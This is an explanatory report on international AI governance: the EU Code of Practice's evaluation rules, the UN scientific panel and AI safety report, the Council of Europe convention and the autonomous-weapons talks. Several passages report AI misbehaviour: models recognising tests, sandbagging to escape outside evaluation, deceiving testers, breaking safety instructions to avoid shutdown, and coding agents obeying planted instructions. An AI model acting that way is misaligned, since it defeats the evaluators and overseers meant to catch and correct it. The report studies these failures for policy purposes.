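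Two months after the Code appeared, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognised it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Recognition does not prove that the model then behaved differently, and researchers can count only the cases they detect. But the increase suggests that developers cannot assume the problem will stay small as training continues.

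How much recognition distorts a result depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10% of the tests it mistakes for ordinary use and never in those it recognises. If it recognises a random 2% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises a random 20.6%, they will measure about 7.9%, which is too low but still a clear warning. But if it recognises exactly the tests in which it would have misbehaved, they will measure zero. The average recognition rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular safety test can be trusted.

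The Code does not specify what a provider should do with such a figure. Its evaluation rules contain no measure of test recognition and no rate above which a result becomes invalid. A provider whose model recognised a fifth of its tests could argue that it had used the best techniques available, and the AI Office would have to judge whether that was true. The finding has thus entered a legally significant text without prior agreement on a measure or a threshold.

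The drafters had good reason to refer to the state of the art, because a rule worded this way can cover better methods as they appear without being rewritten. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, which is slow compared with AI research. The disadvantage is that somebody must decide what the state of the art is. In the second draft, the chairs defined it by what a majority of AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators. This definition is reasonable, but a regulator would struggle to apply it in a dispute without polling the researchers.

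The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had publicly reported about their models with the Code's elicitation requirements. Reported practices include flexible limits on how long a model can work in hacking tests, and biological and chemical tests that count a success if any of five attempts works. The comparison covers only what developers chose to publish, so a company may do more than it reports, and the AI Office may receive details that the public does not.

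### Outside evaluators and two exemptions

Providers must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. The drafters consider 20 working days enough for most evaluations. They also barred providers from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission. A provider that kept the questions could train on them, even by accident, and later models might then recognise them.

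A provider may go without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is sensible while there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives a provider that dislikes outside testing little reason to help create more.

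The other exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer model". To qualify, the new model must score no higher than a reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must also raise no materially different risk scenario and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. A model that deliberately underperformed on those benchmarks might therefore avoid the outside evaluation most likely to detect it. The drafters reduced this danger by placing the benchmarks under the Code's general measure on model evaluations and requiring a safety margin for measurement error, but some danger remains because the comparison still relies on test scores.

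The rules on elicitation also apply only to the full risk assessment, which a provider carries out before release and after certain major changes. During development, the provider can use lighter, automated tests that do not have to meet these rules.

### What changed between the drafts, and who asked for it

The second draft contained numerical targets, which the chairs called key performance indicators. One set the engineering hours for elicitation on the highest risks at 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest project unrelated to safety. Another called for half the evaluations used as evidence for the highest risks to be independently reproduced. These targets were the closest the Code came to numerical thresholds for the quality of safety testing.

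The chairs removed all the numerical targets in the third draft. They explained that several were open to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could reach the number without achieving the purpose. For example, a company could meet a target of sharing three new evaluation tools with other developers by sharing three trivial ones. The objection is fair for these targets, most of which counted effort or paperwork, but it is weaker for a threshold that measures a safety outcome, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past a model's safeguards.

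Some industry lobbying pushed in the same direction. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised the draft for going beyond the AI Act and called for less prescriptive, more outcome-focused measures. In the third draft, the chairs replaced specific cybersecurity requirements with a general goal, citing feedback about prescriptiveness. The goal was a level of protection against well-resourced non-state attackers defined by the research organisation RAND, and companies could choose how to reach it.

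The chairs made other concessions for practical reasons. The first draft would have required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. The chairs dropped this requirement in the second draft, after some respondents warned that company lawyers might insist on approving research into risks before staff could begin it. In the third, they dropped a requirement that companies decide in advance how to respond to serious incidents, after hearing that real incidents were too complex for this.

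Civil society groups objected most strongly to the treatment of fundamental rights. The first two drafts treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that every signatory had to assess. The third moved risks to fundamental rights into an optional category. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, quotes the drafters' explanation that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, deal with these risks better. CDT answered that the existing laws do not cover the risks that arise from the models themselves.

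Discrimination usually happens when someone uses a model for a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, and the user is often better placed than the model's developer to measure it. But a bias in the model can carry over into every product built on it. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made a similar point in her response to the third draft, arguing that regulators set safety standards for a car engine and do not separately certify every vehicle that uses it.

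The critics got part of what they wanted in the final text. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and privacy, when they list the risks their model might pose. But only four risks automatically count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it, and assess it no further.

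Other changes in the last round were mixed. The 16 safety and security commitments became ten, but this may not have reduced the duties, since the chairs had already merged overlapping commitments in the third draft. The final text dropped a duty on larger companies to share evaluation tools and good practice with others, and only recognises the advantages of sharing in a recital (an introductory clause that guides interpretation). It also made the qualifications for evaluators indicative.

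The exemption for similar models probably widened. The third draft gave relief to "safely derived" models, a term that implies descent from a model already found safe. The final definition does not require descent, and the reference model can be one that was on the market before July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The text on access for evaluators became stronger. Under the third draft, companies were to provide the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous evaluation. The final version replaces that phrase with "adequate" access, and its examples include activations and the least restricted version of the model.

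It is hard to tell who asked for these last changes. In the second and third drafts, the chairs added notes explaining many of their revisions, but they usually cited "feedback" without saying whose. The final text has no such notes. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but did not connect them with particular revisions. Outsiders can therefore see that a duty was removed, but not whether providers, governments or the Commission's lawyers objected to it. Notes on the final round would have taken little work and made it easier to judge whether the providers' workshops gave providers undue influence.

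### Legal effect and enforcement

Providers' legal duties come from the AI Act, not the Code, so a provider that places its model on the EU market must fulfil them even if it does not sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

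Signing has practical advantages. The AI Office concentrates on whether a signatory keeps to the Code, while other providers have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. But signing brings no presumption of conformity. The Code states in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could find that a signatory followed the Code and still breached the Act.

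By April 2026, the Commission listed 28 organisations that had signed the whole Code. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, along with many small firms that are unlikely to train a model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

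The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them during the first year. If a signatory to the Code had not yet carried out all its commitments, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

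Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint independent experts for these evaluations, which would let it check a company's results with questions the company has never seen. A model may still recognise a regulator's test as easily as its developer's, so evaluators would have to make their tests resemble ordinary use or study the model's internal workings.

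Such work needs technical staff. When the Code was published, the chairs and vice-chairs backed a proposal to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but said urgent deadlines kept them busy and nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but had recruited experts from leading AI companies by paying more and hiring faster than government usually does.

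The number of models to supervise is also growing. Only a handful had crossed the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk when the law passed, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they asked the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for providers to contest the classification. Otherwise the AI Office would have to spread its evaluators over many models that are no longer among the most capable.

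### Why the Code is not an agreement between states

The signatories are companies, most of the largest of them American, and their signing places no duty on the US government. If an American signatory broke the Code, the EU could act against the company under EU law but would have no claim against the United States. The US, China and other states also could not require the EU to keep the Act in force. EU legislators can weaken it without foreign consent, as they did when they postponed the high-risk duties.

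The AI Act's reach also depends on whether a model enters the European market. A developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use, or sells it only elsewhere, can stay outside the rules that the Code explains. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. States are most likely to distrust one another over models that nobody sells, so a treaty on dangerous AI capabilities would have to deal with these cases.

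The Code may still have influence outside Europe. The chairs called the Safety and Security chapter a possible starting point for global standards, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it may point to the norms that shape global expectations of frontier developers. Commercial incentives are one reason to expect some influence, since a company that has evaluated a model for the EU can use the results everywhere. But a company that finds the rules too costly can delay releasing the model in Europe or not release it there at all.

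Governments could reuse parts of the text more directly, such as the appendix on evaluations, which describes elicitation, access and evaluators' qualifications in terms that would make sense in an international agreement. The chairs urged the AI Office to use what it learns from companies' reports in talks with other governments, while protecting trade secrets. The Act's confidentiality rules limit how much the Office could share, so other states might hear the EU's conclusions without being able to check the evidence.

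The drafting method would be harder to transfer to a treaty. The chairs could reject objections and finish quickly because EU legislators had already imposed the duties, named a regulator and provided for fines. Working groups under international vehicle treaties also draft technical rules, but governments decide whether to accept them. Experts drafting an AI treaty would likewise need governments' consent, and a government that disliked a test could refuse to be bound by it.

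## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's Safety and Security chapter, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began as a British initiative, and co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In both roles, he and his colleagues assess AI research and leave the decisions to governments. Supporters of this design hope governments will at least accept the same facts, even if they disagree about rules.

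### How the two bodies work

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, with support from 28 countries and the EU. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the UK government alone set the procedures for the interim version and gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. Advisers from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on it and record a dissent. The Irish adviser objected that its general tone was "excessively negative", but Bengio decided the wording.

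The UN General Assembly set up its panel in August 2025 without a vote. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. The 40 members include two from the United States and two from China. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs.

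| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Scientists | About 100 contributors to the 2025 edition, under a chair | 40 members, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years from the Secretary-General's list |
| Review | Government nominees comment, and the chair and writers decide | The members settle the text, and governments can give their views in the General Assembly |
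| Policy advice | Makes no recommendations | Must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |

Neither body can make a company hand over evidence. The interim safety report used only published sources, and the UN panel's mandate under the resolution is to analyse "existing research". If a developer keeps a worrying test result to itself, the scientists may never learn of it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. Representatives of 195 states approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Pouget and colleagues credit this procedure with helping the findings enter national and international policy, but a full cycle usually takes five to seven years, which is too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower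 rate, that length would double more than eight times in five years, so systems could handle tasks over 250 times as long as those in the original evidence.

### What the scientists reported about AI failure

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discussed the risk that future systems might conceal unsafe behaviour during tests. By July 2026, the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described deception as "increasingly observed in practice". In laboratory experiments, models trying to avoid a shutdown had violated safety instructions. The panel also warned that models that recognise a test might sandbag (deliberately underperform), either on a person's instructions or of their own accord.

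These findings show that models can deceive but not how often they do so in ordinary use, and the panel gave no rate. It had firmer figures for some other failures. Attackers who planted instructions in documentation or code got popular coding agents to carry out harmful commands in as many as 84% of attempts. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

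The panel linked several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the facts. Some of the evidence for this link is allegations in lawsuits, which show that the harm is plausible but not how common it is.

Safeguards against these failures are limited. Developers have the most control over misuse when they keep a model on their own servers, but the panel judged even that control insufficient. They have almost none over open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Some companies have restricted models that exceeded risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. The panel also found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

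Human oversight is a common answer to this problem, and the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The panel cautioned that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not necessarily improve the outcome. It recommended reserving human review for uncertain cases, ethical judgements and work that nobody can yet check automatically.

Much of the evidence about safety comes from developers, who largely design the tests for their own models. Government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Models may also have memorised the answers to public tests, and many tests have become too easy to be informative. The February 2026 edition of the safety report had also questioned whether red-teaming gives reproducible results. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found that their real-world effects are rarely measured,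 so it could not tell governments which ones work.

Agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be, because Bengio leads both and Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the UN panel, also contributed to the 2025 safety report. The UN panel described its text as a "broad consensus" that members did not have to endorse on every point, so readers cannot tell whether a member doubted the passage on deception or only a forecast about jobs.

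### Why clear evidence may come too late

Both groups of scientists describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened, or the systems may have spread too widely for anyone to control.

Whether governments should adopt a rule now or wait for clear evidence depends partly on how likely that evidence is to arrive in time, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit and fully prevents a failure that would otherwise cost 50, and scientists think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If clear evidence were certain to arrive in time, governments should wait, because they would adopt the rule only if the danger were real. The expected cost of waiting would be 0.1, against 1 for acting immediately. But if there is an even chance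 that the evidence comes too late, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 1), or 2.55, which is more than the cost of acting immediately. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of timely evidence is above about 82%.

Two governments can accept the same science and still choose differently. A government that expects to lose 10 units under the rule, perhaps because it fears losing ground to a rival, should wait even if there is only an even chance of timely evidence, because it would then lose 3 units by waiting and 10 by acting. A scientific panel can narrow disagreement about the probabilities, but it has much less influence over what a government thinks it would lose by accepting a rule.

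The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and described ways to get evidence sooner. Evaluators could replace fixed question sets with realistic tasks, which are harder to memorise but more expensive to build. Researchers could examine a model's internal activations for signs of dishonesty, although outside evaluators would need deeper access to closed models. Developers could share anonymised data on how people use their systems after release, but no common standard exists for this. Governments could expand the databases that record AI incidents.

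The dilemma is weakest for harms that have already happened. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. A government cannot plausibly blame a lack of evidence for delaying action on such material. Loss of control is harder, because conclusive evidence might be an accident that nobody can reverse.

At the launch of the preliminary report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Governments have now had the general warning, but the panel also said that scientists do not know enough about some of the most serious risks. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's statement in the press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI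 will not cause catastrophic harm.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Five days after the report came out, governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The programme set aside an hour for the panel to present its findings, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). On the second day, participants spent nearly three hours discussing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, as the recording of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows.

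The Dialogue has no power to adopt rules. The General Assembly created it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, and limited it to two days a year. The resolution provides for one text from each meeting, a summary that the two co-chairs draft themselves and that does not commit governments to anything. In 2026 the co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

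The summary did appear. An abstract from the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI can support development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity.
- Countries remain divided by unequal access to computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to close the gaps.
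- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to work on common approaches.

Some of the panel's conclusions recur here. It had argued that access to AI does little for a country without the capacity to adapt and govern it, and it had devoted a section to children's rights. None of the four areas covers its findings on deception, loss of control or independent testing. Civil society groups had asked for "red-line provisions" in the summary, including a ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, but the four areas contain no prohibitions.

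The co-chairs were looking for topics on which delegations agreed. Most governments have a direct interest in computing power and skills, but far fewer have companies that build the most advanced models. Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process could reduce an AI agreement to the lowest common denominator, and the list from Geneva fits that description.

The panel will present its first comprehensive report at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting are to hold consultations between governments on "common understandings on priority areas". Governments may therefore go a little further and agree on a text themselves, though still not a binding one. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both the panel and the Dialogue. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether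 to continue the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

In an interview before the Geneva meeting, Ressa said that the UN is the body that could deal with the technology, and that "the question is, will its Member States move?" (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

### Should the assessors also write specifications?

Pouget and colleagues recommend that assessments inform policy without prescribing it, so that the scientists keep their credibility and stay out of international disputes. Rival governments have particular reason to prefer such assessments. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to a model's weights (the parameters it learns in training), and that the US has no incentive to restrict its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. American and Chinese scientists can still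 agree that models sometimes deceive their testers, because that finding commits neither government to inspections. If the same panel drafted inspection rules, both governments would have much stronger reasons to influence who sat on it and what it wrote.

The General Assembly set up the panel without a vote, which is modest evidence for this argument. It isn't stronger evidence because the resolution required little of anyone. It excluded military AI and gave the panel no authority over states or companies. Avoiding recommendations also doesn't guarantee that scientists' work will be accepted, since the US withheld its support from the February 2026 safety report.

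Governments find it harder to disown a text they have approved. Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted the UN to involve governments in writing its report, much as the IPCC does, while a separate group of scientists produced a faster annual report on advanced AI. They acknowledged that governments might dilute the findings, and that critics accuse the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. But they warned that a scientist-led report under the UN could dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy of government involvement.

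The General Assembly chose a design close to the one they warned against. The panel's report covers topics from crop forecasts to AI toys and discusses deception only briefly. But despite its broad mandate, the panel made the weakness of current safeguards its central warning.

The objection to separating assessment from rule-writing is that it leaves nobody responsible for turning findings into specifications. For example, the panel wrote that human oversight is "not yet operationalized as a measurable requirement" and that people need concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. A specification would have to supply these expectations. It might require that an agent stop within a certain number of seconds after an operator's command, that the operator be able to undo certain actions, and that a named person approve the rest. Testers would also need to know how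 many trials to run and how many failures to tolerate. The panel's mandate allows it to report that these details are missing, but not to require anyone to adopt them. The Dialogue, which received the report, discusses policy and has no drafting group either.

This gap results partly from a political choice. States wrote the panel's mandate and could have created a technical drafting body alongside it. They did not, which is consistent with the view that governments are reluctant to accept binding rules. The state of the science also matters, since a drafting body could write a test of whether an agent can be stopped much sooner than it could write a reliable test for hidden objectives.

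The separation need not be complete. Scientists can compare test methods and report their error rates without deciding how much risk a society should accept. The resolution already lets the panel form working groups and publish thematic briefs, so it could assess which tests for deception give reproducible results. Governments would then choose the thresholds and decide whether to make the tests compulsory.

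Such briefs would probably attract more lobbying than a general report. A company whose model does badly on one test would want the panel to favour another, and might withhold data that supported the first. Conflict-of-interest rules help, but they apply only to panel members, not to the companies that supply the evidence. The panel would also have to update its advice as models changed, which is difficult for a body that produces one main report a year.

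Even if a good test existed, it is unclear which legal agreement would adopt it. The ozone treaty's assessment panels advise governments that already have a treaty to adjust, whereas the UN's AI panel reports to a forum for discussion. The panel reviewed other forums where developers, governments and scientists meet, including AI summits, ISO and IEC's AI committee and the network of safety institutes, and found each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggested a permanent UN platform for dialogue among the three groups. To produce specifications, the platform would also need technical staff and instructions from governments to do so. The consultations of 2027 could propose both.

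## The Council of Europe convention and the autonomous weapons talks

States have negotiated one treaty on AI in general, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, and it contains no tests or thresholds. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and worked out definitions and controls in some detail. In November 2026, however, they again failed to agree to negotiate a binding text.

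### What the convention requires of states

The Council of Europe's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the US, worked on the convention for two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council's explanatory report lists the earlier texts they took into account, including the OECD's 2019 AI principles and a declaration on manipulation by algorithms.

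The Council of Europe opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty's main duties are phrased with the word "shall", but qualifiers such as "as appropriate" let each state decide most of what those duties require.

| Subject | What a state must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 16) | Have measures for the "identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation of risks" | Which systems need testing, by what method, and what result is good enough |
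| Reliability (Article 12) | Take measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliability | Whether to set any quality or security requirements |
| Oversight of AI systems (Article 8) | Ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks" | What is adequate, and whether a person must be able to stop the system |
| Oversight of compliance (Article 26) | Have an independent mechanism with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources" | Which body does this, and what powers it needs |
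| Bans (Article 16) | Assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban | Whether to impose one |

Article 16 is the most detailed. A state's measures must take account of how severe and probable the harm is, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes.

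Suppose two states each introduce a chatbot that advises people on welfare benefits. One requires a thousand test questions in every language applicants speak and rejects the chatbot if more than 1% of the answers are wrong. The other asks the supplier for a short report on the tests it chose to run. Both could plausibly claim to have met Article 16, although only the first would know how often its chatbot gives wrong answers.

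Each state must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably. Article 23 gives it no power to inspect AI systems or penalise a state.

*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law article, argues that the treaty's general principles can still guide the development of human rights standards. This seems most likely for discrimination and surveillance, where courts can apply existing rights. The principles would help less with hidden objectives in AI systems, which judges would have no reliable way to detect.

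### Companies, national security and unreleased models

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A state must also address the risks from all other companies, but it can choose between applying the treaty's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". The state declares its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty and can amend the declaration at any time. The Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) shows that Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures.

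The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act. What the treaty requires in practice of companies in the EU therefore depends on the Act, which still lacks most of its harmonised standards. The EU ratified the convention in May 2026, and in June its legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The convention contains no technical minimum that the other signatories could have used to assess the postponement.

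States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might apply to a laboratory experiment in which a model attacked outside computers, but probably not to one in which it only deceived its testers. The convention therefore does not cover many of the failures that safety researchers study before a model's release.

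Article 25 partly makes up for this by requiring states to share, as appropriate, relevant information about AI's effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that arise "in research contexts" and in the private sector. A government could use it to pass on its safety institute's findings, but the recipients would have no duty to act on them.

### The HUDERIA method

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's Committee on AI adopted a separate risk assessment method called HUDERIA, named after the human rights, democracy and rule of law it is meant to protect. Assessors first examine an AI system's context to find out what could go wrong and whether a full assessment is worthwhile. They consult the people the system may affect, then judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Finally, they plan how to reduce the harms and provide remedies, and repeat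 the process as the system or its setting changes.

For the benefits chatbot, assessors would ask who applies for benefits and in which languages, talk to applicants, and consider how many people could lose income because of a wrong answer and whether they could recover it. They would need test results to estimate the probability of this harm. HUDERIA calls for the estimate but does not prescribe the test questions or a maximum error rate, so it is closer to a management standard than to a technical specification.

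HUDERIA is also not binding. The convention does not mention it, and a state can adopt it, adapt parts of it or use another method. The method is easy to update because no state has to ratify a new version, but a state can also ignore it without breaching any obligation.

### One ratification in two years

By 23 October 2026, the Dutch register listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from states that are. Fifteen of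 these states have signed, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland. The US signed on the first day but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

Until the convention enters into force, its duties bind nobody and there is no Conference of the Parties. The conference could eventually help to close the translation gap, because it can consider amendments and propose ways to bring in experts. The preamble also provides for further instruments on specific issues, which could include a protocol on testing, though no state would have to join it.

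States could agree on this treaty while the science was immature because none of its duties depends on a particular test. The exemptions and flexible wording fit the view that states avoid commitments that would constrain them. A more charitable explanation is that nearly 60 states with different legal systems took part in the negotiations, and general principles let each of them use its existing laws. Even if the parties wanted stricter rules, the convention has no technical body to develop them from research findings.

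### Defining an autonomous weapon

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 parties. Each type of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers, has a separate protocol that binds only the states that join it. In an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traced the talks on autonomous weapons to a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Discussions under the weapons convention started the next year.

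In 2023, the parties asked a group of governmental experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair prepared a draft and revised it over several sessions. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 countries supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

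The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes it in detail. The experts described a lethal autonomous weapon as a weapon combined with technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. They excluded cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and timing.

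Many drones in the war in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. The experts' description appears not to cover such a drone if an operator has chosen a particular tank and the moment to strike it, even though software guides the final approach. It does cover a drone sent to attack any tank it finds in an area. The same aircraft could do both with different software or orders, so an inspector could not classify it by looking at the hardware.

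The experts did not reduce human control to a single measure. They listed ways for each state to maintain it:

- keep the weapon under a responsible human chain of command
- set appropriate limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily

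They also stated that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

These measures are more concrete than the "adequate" oversight in the Council of Europe's treaty, because a commander can be given a maximum area or duration. But the experts did not supply the numbers, and the right limits would vary with the setting, since an hour of autonomous operation over open sea endangers fewer civilians than a minute over a city.

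The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, made a more basic criticism of the report, that the experts had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law but had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support among the experts, but the final report does not include it.

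### The November 2026 conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argued that the elements were ready for a year of negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed this and said that states should settle the remaining questions during the negotiations, not in another round of discussion.

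The US wanted a non-binding document, arguing that governments could apply it immediately, without waiting for ratifications, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Russia also opposed a binding agreement, and Mother Jones reports that Israel did too. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

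日本時事新聞 compared the main proposals with the final decision:

| Proposal or decision | Text to produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Alternative in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
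| Decision | Document whose legal nature stays open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts, who previously had only to collect the elements of a document, will now write it in full and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

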